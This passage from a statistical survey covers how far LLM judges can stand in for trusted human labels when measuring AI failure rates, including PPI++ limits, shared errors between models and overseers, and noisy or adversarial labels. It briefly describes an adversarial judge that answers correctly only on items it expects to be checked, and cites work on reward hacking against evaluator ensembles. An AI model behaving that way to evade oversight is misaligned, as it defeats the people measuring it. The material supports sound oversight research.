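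A judge that passes every answer is useless, but it agrees with the trusted labels on a share *b* of the answers. Any judge that meets the condition makes at least as many mistakes as this one, but can still be informative if its mistakes are of a different kind. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good. The most informative judge that the condition allows flags all ten bad answers and ten good ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. As bad answers become rarer, ρ² for this kind of judge approaches one half and the factor approaches two.

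A more accurate judge's labels can multiply the trusted sample by a larger factor. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε no greater than 1, that factor is at most 2/ε. A judge that errs on 2 percent of answers from a model that fails on 10 percent has an ε of 0.2, so the factor is at most ten. The actual factor may be lower. In the 200-answer example, the judge errs on 17 answers and the model on 36, which allows a factor of up to 4.2, but the actual factor is 1.9.

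Shared mistakes can bring the factor close to one. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. Whenever this model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer, since only one is possible, and marks the model as correct. The only answers the judge marks as wrong are ones the model got right. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125. Without correction, the judge would also rank a set of such models in exactly the reverse order, because better models disagree with it more often.

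They then measured the correlations on real benchmarks and calculated the ceiling from them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. The ceiling stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The theorem does not apply to that case because those judges made many fewer mistakes than Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two chatbot replies, the ceiling approached two for some of the six models but did not reach it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

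These models are from 2024 or earlier. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so it applies equally to current models, but the measured correlations may not hold for them.

### Why agreement is a poor guide

The first section showed that a judge with a high agreement rate can have a large bias. A judge with a high agreement rate can also be unbiased and still not reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Suppose 5 percent of answers are bad and the judge flags 5 percent at random. It flags the correct share of answers and agrees with the trusted labels on 90.5 percent of them, but ρ is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased judge with ρ equal to zero exists for every agreement rate from 50 percent up to, but not including, 100 percent. The lack of bias doesn't help the developer, because confirming it requires trusted labels, and measuring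 the bias of such a judge takes as many of them as measuring the failure rate directly.

Two judges with nearly the same agreement rate can differ greatly in how much they add to the trusted labels. The judge in the 200-answer example agrees with people on 91.5 percent of answers, and its verdicts make the trusted labels worth 1.9 times their number. A judge about as lenient as those Jain and colleagues tested on student feedback might catch 25 percent of invalid feedback and accept 96 percent of valid feedback. If 7.5 percent of the feedback is invalid, this judge agrees with the trusted labels 91 percent of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.06, so its verdicts make the trusted labels worth only 1.06 times their number.

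What separates them is mainly the share of bad answers they catch, 61 percent compared with 25. Agreement hides this when most answers are good. Dorner and colleagues suggest looking instead at *B*, the average of *p* and *q*, and prove that

4*b*(1 − *b*)(2*B* − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2*B* − 1|.

In the 200-answer example, *B* is 0.80, so ρ² must lie between 0.21 and 0.59. They also show that if *B* is at least one half, ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*. In that case, a judge that catches a quarter of the bad answers has a factor of at most 1.33, however well it does on the good ones.

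High agreement is also unnecessary for some purposes. In another of their MMLU tests, a simulated judge gave the right answer only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not favor any of them.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. It is a better guide for pass/fail labels, but a judge with a high kappa can still need correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which one judge had a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Tests on that judge's uncorrected verdicts still found a nonexistent difference about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

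### From correlation to sample size

A developer planning an evaluation can start with *n*\*, the number of trusted labels it would take without a judge. With plenty of proxy labels, the number falls to about *n*\* × (1 − ρ²). To estimate a failure rate near 18 percent to within 2 points, with 95 percent confidence,

*n*\* = 1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 / 0.02² ≈ 1,418.

The table gives the number of trusted labels for several judges, first with unlimited proxy labels and then with 10,000 answers in all.

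| ρ² | Ceiling on the factor | Trusted labels, unlimited answers | Trusted labels, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,418 | 1,418 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1,134 | 1,168 |
| 0.47 (the example) | 1.9 | 745 | 799 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 709 | 763 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 142 | 163 |

Halving the margin to one point would quadruple the *n*\* of 1,418. Even with a judge whose ρ² is 0.5, people would then need to label more than 2,800 answers.

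The last column uses a formula from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), which sets the number of human reviews before the study, as in a clinical trial. In Kim's examples, running the judge on more answers is more worthwhile when ρ² is high. If *n*\* is 100 and ρ² is 0.8, increasing the answers from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human reviews from 33 to 25. If ρ² is 0.1, the same increase lowers it only from 95 to 92.

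Comparing two models usually takes more labels than measuring one. Suppose their failure rates are 18 and 15 percent, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With separate prompts for each model, this takes about 2,400 trusted labels per model, or 1,200 if ρ² is 0.5 for both. Giving both models the same prompts often helps, because some of the variation cancels. But Chen and colleagues point out that the savings from proxy labels then depend on how well the differences in proxy labels correlate with the differences in trusted labels. A judge can track each model's quality fairly well but be poor at telling which model did better on a given prompt, or the reverse.

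The best λ for comparing two models also differs from the best λ for evaluating either one alone. Dorner and colleagues derive the λ for comparisons, but warn that using a different λ for each pair gives the same model different scores. The results may then not form a consistent ranking.

These calculations require an estimate of ρ² before the labels are collected, usually from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.6 and the true value is 0.4, the developer in the 18 percent example will collect 567 labels instead of 851, and the margin will be about 2.4 points instead of 2. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Arawjo suggests a rough cutoff of 0.4 for using a judge, based on simulations with 1,000 judged items. At that value, the trusted labels were worth about 1.6 times their number on average. At 0.2, they were worth 1.06 times their number in the worst case.

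### When there are too few labels to set λ

The calculations so far assume the best λ, which the developer can only estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that tuning λ is "essentially never worse" than leaving the proxy out, but that guarantee applies to large samples, and the savings matter most in small samples.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact cost for the case where proxy labels are practically unlimited. If both labels follow a normal distribution, the variance of PPI++ divided by that of the trusted labels alone is

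[*m* − (*m* − 2)ρ²] / (*m* − 1).

Here *m* equals *n* if the developer uses the same labels to set λ and estimate the average. It equals *n*/2 with cross-fitting, in which the developer sets λ on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, swaps the halves and averages the two results. PPI++ improves on the trusted labels alone only if the correlation is larger than 1/√(*m* − 2). With 20 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.24, or 0.35 with cross-fitting. With 200 labels, it must exceed 0.07, or 0.10 with cross-fitting.

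These thresholds are low, and using a judge that falls short of them increases the variance only slightly. By the same formula, a judge with no correlation raises the variance by about 5 percent at 20 labels (11 percent with cross-fitting) and by half a percent at 200.

Real data can require more trusted labels than the normal formula predicts. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on protein data, using proxy labels from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structure. The correlation was 0.81, for which the formula predicts a gain from four trusted labels on, or eight with cross-fitting. The gain actually began at 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting.

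The confidence interval is a bigger problem than the estimate. The usual calculation treats λ as if it were known in advance, and always gives a narrower interval than the trusted labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. On the protein data with 20 labels, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 87 percent of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals that were about as reliable as those from the trusted labels alone.

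Using the same labels twice also biases the estimate. If the judge flags a share *s* of answers, the formula in *No Free Lunch* gives an average error of −λ(1 − 2*s*)/*n*. In the 200-answer example, the estimated failure rate is about 0.3 points too low on average, which is small compared with the margin of 3.9 points. With 20 labels, it would be 3 points too low.

A developer can also shrink λ toward zero. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) likewise found that PPI++ sometimes did worse than the trusted labels alone when those were few. Like any regression slope, λ tends to vary widely when the developer fits it to few points. The paper shrinks λ with ridge regression, which adds a positive number to its denominator. On several scientific datasets, this matched or beat the trusted labels alone.

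Arawjo recommends at least 30 trusted labels for each system or condition and refuses to report corrected statistics below 15. Chen and colleagues found that their planning formulas were least accurate below about 25 labels. Samples this small are enough for the correction to work roughly as intended, but they leave a wide margin of error, which would be about ten points with 30 labels and the judge from the example.

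### Rare failures

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. Finding no failures in *n* trusted labels therefore rules out rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trusted labels with no failures.

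PPI++ gives a misleading answer when the trusted sample contains no failures. *Y* is then zero for every item, so its covariance with the judge's labels is zero and so is the estimated λ. The method returns a failure rate of exactly zero with an interval of zero width, whether the sample has 50 labels or 30,000. The developer has to use the 3/*n* bound instead.

When failures are rare, the judge adds little even if the sample contains a few of them, because ρ² falls with the failure rate. For a judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of good answers, ρ² is 0.66 at a failure rate of 18 percent, 0.21 at 1.8 percent, and 0.0015 at 1 in 10,000. At the lowest rate, the judge raises about 500 false alarms for each real failure it catches, so counting flags barely helps to estimate the number of failures.

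Chen and colleagues found this with skin images, 1.8 percent of which showed melanoma. Their best model distinguished melanomas from harmless spots reasonably well, scoring the melanoma higher in 83 percent of pairs containing one of each. Yet its ρ² was below 0.05, and it reduced the number of trusted labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

Having people check every answer the judge flags is a sensible way to find failures, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. If the judge passes 95 percent of answers, showing that missed failures make up less than 1 in 10,000 of all answers still requires people to check about 28,500 passed answers and find no failures. The developer could avoid most of this work by assuming that the judge catches, say, nine failures in ten, but testing that assumption requires a collection of real failures, which the developer lacks. The developer could provoke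 failures to test the judge on, but the judge may detect these more easily than failures that occur in ordinary use.

### Ways around the ceiling

The limit of two applies only when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. Dorner and colleagues concede that some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and that a developer with plenty of data could train a specialized judge. In both cases ε can be small and the savings large. They also note that many applications use cheaper, weaker models, which a leading model can judge well.

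This is probably the best reply to the ceiling, but it is weakest where trusted labels are hardest to get. Answers that are easy for a judge to check are often fairly easy for people to check too, so trusted labels are less scarce. With Mallen and Belrose's subtly insecure code, for instance, checking is the difficult part.

A judge can also give a graded score instead of a verdict. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer. The factor rose for every model, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was about 5 percent lower than the judge's. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version of the limit for graded scores, which applies if the scores, once adjusted to match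 the true frequencies, give the correct label an average probability of at most *b*.

That version covers only PPI++, which multiplies the score by a single number. Chen and colleagues note that with graded scores, the best correction can be a curve that gives the average trusted label at each score. Eyre and Madras fit an S-shaped curve. Such a curve can lower the variance further, but the developer has to learn its shape from the trusted sample.

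Stratification offers a smaller gain. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics, and on those the factor can exceed two. Dorner and colleagues looked for such topics among the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was higher in most subjects than on the whole test, but below two in every subject. When the stronger Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects.

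Stratification also lets the developer have people rate more answers on the topics where the judge is unreliable. In an example by Kim, half of 1,000 answers are on a topic where ρ² is 0.8 and half are on one where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes about 101 ratings if people label both topics at the same rate, and 94 if they label more of the second. The largest reduction in ratings Kim reports from this uneven allocation is 12.9 percent.

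The proof that PPI++ is optimal also does not cover methods that use the content of the items. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tests one such method on human preferences between pairs of responses. A language model's preferences correlated only weakly with the human ones, and PPI++ was barely better than using the human labels alone. The method that uses content first used logistic regression to find the comparisons on which the model tended to agree with people, and it had a lower error at every sample size tested, from 100 to 500 human labels. The regression has to be fitted to human labels, so the gain may be harder to get with only 20 or 30 of them.

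## Mathematical results: when no correction is possible

The sample-size formulas assume that every item had a chance of entering the trusted sample and that the trusted labels are right. If either assumption fails, part of the error remains no matter how many labels people add. In statistics, a quantity is not identified if two different values of it would produce exactly the same data. Describing two situations that produce the same data but differ in that quantity is enough to prove that it is not identified.

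### When people can check only some tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding model succeeds. People can check 80 percent of its tasks, and the corrected success rate on those is 95 percent. The other 20 percent are too hard to check. If *x* is the success rate on them, then

overall rate = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *x* = 0.76 + 0.2*x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate can be anything from 76 to 96 percent. A model that fails every uncheckable task would produce the same trusted labels as one that succeeds at all of them. With 200 trusted labels, sampling error widens the range to about 74 to 98 percent, and even 20,000 labels only narrow it to 75.8 to 96.2 percent.

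The judge can grade the uncheckable tasks too, but nobody knows its bias there. Suppose it passes 97 percent of the checkable tasks, two points too many, and 90 percent of the uncheckable ones. Subtracting two points from both gives an overall rate of 93.6 percent. This assumes the judge is equally lenient on both kinds of task, which is doubtful because whatever makes a task hard for people to check may also make it hard for the judge. A more cautious developer might assume only that the judge is between 0 and 20 points too lenient on the uncheckable tasks. The overall rate is then between 90 and 94 percent, a useful range whose width comes entirely from the assumption. Economists call this approach partial identification.

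*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a clothing-image classifier that must also work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Even with a set limit on how much the rotation could change the error rate, no number of labels on the original images brought the uncertainty within the target, but labeling both original and rotated images did.

If people cannot label some of the data, the developer can still make a narrower claim about the data they can label. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the share of problematic comments among those that moderators labeled from the share among those they never labeled. Similarly, a developer can use a trusted sample of checkable tasks to report the success rate on such tasks, but in AI alignment, developers often want an automated judge because of the tasks people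 cannot check.

### Reweighting and overlap

The problem is less severe if the trusted sample has too few items of some kind, but at least some. Suppose half of the model's tasks are hard, but hard tasks make up only 10 percent of the trusted sample because they take longer to check. The judge's pass rate is 2 percentage points too high on easy tasks and 20 points too high on hard ones. The average bias in the trusted sample is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points, but across all the model's tasks it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 points.

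The developer can fix this by weighting each trusted item by its density ratio, which is how much likelier such an item is in the population than in the trusted sample. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a hard task and 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, for an easy one. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 ≈ 11 points.

This works only under an assumption called covariate shift. The mix of items may differ between the trusted sample and the population, but items that look the same to the developer must have the same chance of each label in both. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) treats this as equivalent to assuming that labels are "missing at random", meaning that whether an item lacks a label can depend on its visible features but not on the label itself. The assumption fails if people skip the hard tasks that confuse them and the model fails those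 more often than other hard tasks.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of item in the population must have some chance of entering the trusted sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that several extensions of PPI explicitly require the chance of labeling to stay above a fixed positive number for every kind of item. The uncheckable tasks violate this condition. Their density ratio would be 0.2 / 0, so no weight can make the checkable tasks represent them.

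As overlap shrinks, the variance grows, because a few items carry most of the weight. If hard tasks make up half of the population and a share *s* of the trusted sample, and the judge's errors vary equally on both kinds of task, then *n* weighted labels are about as precise as this many labels from a representative sample:

*n* / [0.25/*s* + 0.25/(1 − *s*)].

| Hard tasks in the trusted sample | Density ratio of a hard task | What 200 labels are worth |
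|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 |
| 10% | 5 | 72 |
| 1% | 50 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 500 | less than 1 |

In the last row, most samples of 200 would contain no hard task at all.

Theorists therefore often assume a limit on the density ratio, which controls the variance, as *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops the limit and estimates ratios that can be arbitrarily large. The ratio must still exist, so this does not help with items that never enter the sample.

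Density ratios become large quickly when a model takes many steps. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a new way of choosing actions, such as a treatment plan for sepsis, would perform, using records of an older one. It adds simulated cases and corrects their bias with a method based on PPI. A record's density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so if the new plan is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *PERRY* sometimes caps the largest ratios at a level that grows with the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 records and a cap of 100, this record would count for about a tenth of what it should. The cap lowers the variance but adds a bias that the paper's theorems do not cover.

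*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights in preference training because people and the AI judge may have labeled responses from different models. Training itself can also reduce overlap, since the model's answers become less like the ones people labeled.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

Now suppose that the trusted sample is perfectly representative but people make mistakes. Let *H* be the label a person gives, which may differ from the correct label *Y*. The expected value of the PPI estimate is then

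E[*f*] + E[*H* − *f*] = E[*H*].

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge's labels cancel out, and the estimate converges to the rate at which people flag answers. Whenever a person and the judge disagree, PPI treats the person's label as correct, so if the judge was right, the correction adds an error.

Mistakes that people and the judge share are worse, because they look like agreement. In the earlier example with 200 trusted labels, people and the judge both passed 161 answers. Suppose ten of those answers contain a false statement that neither noticed. The true rate is then 46 in 200, or 23 percent, but PPI still gives 17.5 percent, with an interval from 13.5 to 21.5. The data would be the same if all 161 answers were fine. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

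Shared mistakes also make the judge look better than it is. It catches 61 percent of false statements when measured against the people's labels but only 48 percent when measured against the correct labels, and its ρ² drops from 0.47 to 0.34. The developer therefore gets a narrower interval than the judge's accuracy justifies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that error rates measured against human labels describe a judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy.

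The choice of trusted raters can matter more than anything about the judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. A developer who checked only whether the raters were consistent would have accepted either group, but the two groups lead to opposite conclusions about the judge.

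Adding more labelers per item, or more similar judges to a panel, doesn't help much if they share a bias. In *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

### Errors that models share with their overseers

Developers sometimes use a stronger model's verdicts as the trusted labels. This is safe only if the stronger model errs on different items from the judge and the model under evaluation. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is discouraging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in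 Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were also more similar among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for the consequences. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each of two overseers accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The chance that both accept it is

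*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two overseers have error rates of 10 and 5 percent on false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises this share to about 2.1 percent. The share can't exceed 5 percent, the error rate of the better overseer.

The paper tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. When paired models gave verdicts as text, both accepted 13.3 percent of false claims on average. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reduced this to 9.1 percent. The improvement came from higher accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the text verdicts. Pairing models from different families, a common recommendation, lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the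 share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. A second overseer's accuracy therefore probably matters more than its model family.

Judges built in different ways can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model that also grades against a rubric. The paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels.

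People seem to share fewer errors with models than models share with each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot AI-generated images that could serve as legal evidence. Correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any single model. This is a good reason to prefer trusted labels from people to those from a stronger model, though people and models still share some errors.

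Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot find errors shared by all the judges from their scores alone. Each judge's score is the answer's quality plus that judge's error, so an answer that every judge overrates by two points gets the same scores as one that is two points better and judged without the shared error.

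Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a similar proof for yes-or-no labels. Let θ be the true share of bad answers, and let *p* be the observed frequency of some pattern of votes, such as "the first two models flag it and the third does not". If each pattern is equally common among good and bad answers, then

(1 − θ)*p* + θ*p* = *p*

for every θ from 0 to 1, so the votes carry no information about θ. Assuming that bad answers get at least as many flags on average as good ones doesn't help, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption.

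The developer can get bounds from outside evidence about a judge's error rates. If the judge catches at least a share *a* of bad answers, passes at least a share *b* of good ones, and flags a share *w* of all answers, then

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ θ ≤ *w* / *a*.

If a judge flags 12 percent of answers, catches at least 60 percent of bad ones and passes at least 95 percent of good ones, then θ is between about 7 and 20 percent. These bounds hold no matter how different judges' errors depend on each other, but *a* and *b* have to come from correct labels.

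One kind of shared error can be proved without labels. One number can't be both smaller and larger than another, so if two models each accept both of those claims, they share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* used such pairs of opposite claims to show that at least 11 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false. The actual figure was as high as 37 percent. In most of the remaining errors, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right when there are no labels.

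### Correcting the trusted labels

The most dependable repair is to check the human labels against more reliable ones. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use three levels of labels. A classifier labels everything, people label a random sample, and an expert gives a final label to a random part of that sample. An inner correction uses the expert's labels to correct the human labels, and an outer correction uses the result to correct the classifier's. Both have the form of AIPW, so the method remains valid however biased the human labels are, provided the expert is right and the selection probabilities are known. In simulations, its error was 10 to 17 percent lower than when the trusted sample contained only the expert's labels.

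In the example, suppose the expert rechecks a random 40 of the 161 answers that people and the judge both passed, and finds two false statements. Each of the 40 stands for about four answers, so the estimate rises by about eight answers in 200, or four percentage points.

Many labeling projects send an item to the expert only if two labelers disagree. This saves money, but the expert never sees mistakes that the labelers share, which is another case of the missing-part problem. Chew and Williams allow the expert to review disagreements more often, but they require some chance of review for every item on which the labelers agree.

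Without an expert, the developer needs assumptions about how people err. If people catch 80 percent of false answers, never flag a correct one, and flag 18 percent of all answers, then 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 percent are false. But the developer still needs a source for the 80 percent figure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to correct the judge's error rates as well, under the further assumption that people and the judge err independently given the correct label. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes a similar assumption about several human coders, and also assumes that a text affects their labels only through its true category. A misleading text that fools everyone violates both assumptions.

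Another approach uses two imperfect references instead of one. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. If two references have independent errors, measuring the judges' apparent errors against each reference and comparing the results removes the noise. They recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact program check and a separate judge.

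Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, goes further and lets the references share the judges' errors to an unknown degree. Let *K* be the covariance between two judges' scores, *P* the covariance between the two references, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances of the judges with each reference. If a single shared error affects them all, then

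variance of true quality = (*K* × *P* − *M*₁ × *M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂),

and from this one can calculate how strongly each reference shares the judges' errors. The formula depends heavily on its model. An error that affects the judges and references equally counts as quality, and covariances reveal nothing about a constant leniency. Sunkavalli tried a preliminary check of the model on a panel of human raters and a panel of LLM judges from six providers, and both failed it.

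### When the untrusted data are adversarial

PPI can correct a judge that an adversary designed, as long as the adversary does not know which items people will check. An adversary who did know could give correct labels on those items and false ones everywhere else, so the measured bias would be zero. Collecting all the proxy labels before drawing the trusted sample at random prevents this.

This repair is unavailable if the untrusted data are complete records that nobody can recheck. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 reports of how long software fixes took and suspects that the seller invented some of them. The developer also has a few reports that have been verified. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls this problem semi-verified learning. A fraction α of the untrusted data consists of real draws from the distribution of interest, and the verified data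 come from the same distribution. The rest of the untrusted data is arbitrary, and someone who has seen the real data may have chosen it to mislead.

If nothing is assumed about the untrusted data, they cannot reduce the number of verified points needed, because all the reports might be invented and could then look the same whatever the truth is. It is more useful to ask what becomes possible if α is known to be above some positive number.

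Suppose α = ½, and half of the reports average 30 minutes while the other half average 90, with the same spread. Either half could be the real one, and no method can determine which from the reports alone, however many there are. But only two candidates are left, so if the spread is small, one verified repair that took 33 minutes is enough to identify the half averaging 30 as the real one.

List-decodable learning generalizes this by returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. For averages, Charikar and colleagues prove that about 1/α candidates are enough if the real data have a limited spread. Invented data can't move the average far if they resemble the real data, and if they look very different, they form a separate cluster with its own candidate. Each cluster needs roughly a fraction α of the data, so there can be only about 1/α clusters.

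Choosing among *m* candidates on the list takes on the order of log *m* verified points. Suppose a wrong candidate has a one-in-two chance of fitting any verified point. It then has a 1/2ᵏ chance of fitting *k* of them, so the chance that any wrong candidate fits all *k* is at most *m*/2ᵏ. Bringing this below 5 percent takes 15 verified points for 1,000 candidates and 25 for a million.

The savings are largest when the developer wants to estimate many numbers at once. If the developer uses only 100 verified points to estimate an average with 10,000 components, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical total error is √(10,000 / 100) = 10. The error in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of components, but it grows as α shrinks, roughly as √(log(2/α) / α).

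Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can give a more accurate answer when the data are normally distributed. To reach an error of ε, the logarithm of the list's length must be of the order log²(1/α) / ε², and a list of this length is enough. Choosing from the list then takes on the order of log²(1/α) / ε⁴ verified points, so halving the error multiplies the number of verified points by 16. The method also needs an enormous amount of untrusted data, because one term in the number of untrusted points required is exponential in the length of the list.

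PPI needs no assumption about the quality of the proxy labels, but it needs a representative trusted sample large enough to measure their bias. Semi-verified learning can work with far fewer trusted points, but only if some of the untrusted data are real and the real data are well behaved. Its trusted points must also be correct and come from the right distribution, so it doesn't help when tasks can't be checked or experts are mistaken.

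### Crowds with a dishonest majority

The fraction of honest data can be very small if each source provides several labels. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider reviewers who each rate *r* randomly chosen items as good or bad. A fraction α of them are honest and make independent mistakes at a rate *p*. The correct labels of nearly all items can be recovered from a fixed number of verified ones, however many items there are, if

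α > 1 / (2 − 2*p*)ʳ.

If honest reviewers make no mistakes and rate ten items each, just over one in 1,024 reviewers needs to be honest. If they make mistakes 10 percent of the time, about one in 357 does.

The case *r* = 2 shows why. Two items have four possible patterns of ratings. If more than a quarter of reviewers are honest and make no mistakes, the correct pattern appears in more than a quarter of the reports on that pair. At least one other pattern then appears in less than a quarter, so the method can rule it out. Ruling out a pattern for every pair leaves only a few substantially different ways to label all the items, and the method uses the verified items to choose among them. If exactly a quarter are honest, the others can submit the three wrong patterns equally often, which makes all four patterns equally common and leaves no information in the reports.

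This result is mainly of theoretical interest because it requires on the order of *n*ʳ reviewers, where *n* is the number of items and *r* is the number each reviewer rates. For 100 items, that is about 10,000 reviewers if each rates two items, but 10²⁰ if each rates ten.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, need far fewer crowd labels to train a classifier when, for example, 80 percent of workers may be dishonest. The number of questions to a trusted labeler does not depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose the honest 20 percent are wrong at most 1 percent of the time. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2 percent of all votes, with 80 percent from dishonest workers and 0.2 percent from honest ones, so any answer above that threshold must be right. An answer can pass the threshold only if most of the dishonest workers tell the truth. If no answer passes,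 the method can ask the trusted labeler and drop every worker who was wrong, including the dishonest workers who lied.

The theorem requires the honest workers' error rate to be below α/16, which is 1.25 percent in this example. Few crowds contain a group this accurate, especially on questions with a popular wrong answer. Zeng and Shen cite a study in which more than 60 percent of people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If every worker believed that, the vote would be unanimous, and the method would accept the wrong answer without asking the trusted labeler.

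## Simulations: which correction for an LLM judge

A developer with a representative trusted sample and correct labels still has to choose a correction method. PPI measures the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's estimate. An older method estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then uses those rates to infer the true failure rate from the judge's verdicts. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true failure rate and the judge's error rates, so they can count how often each method finds the true failure rate.

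### Working backward from the judge's error rates

The older method needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If θ is the true share of bad answers, the judge's flags consist of the bad answers it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake:

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

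Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often.

In the 200-answer table, the judge flagged 22 of the 36 bad answers and passed 161 of the 164 good ones, so its sensitivity is 0.611 and its specificity 0.982. It flagged 12 percent of the other 10,000 answers. The corrected rate is

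(0.12 + 0.982 − 1) / (0.611 + 0.982 − 1) ≈ 17.2 percent.

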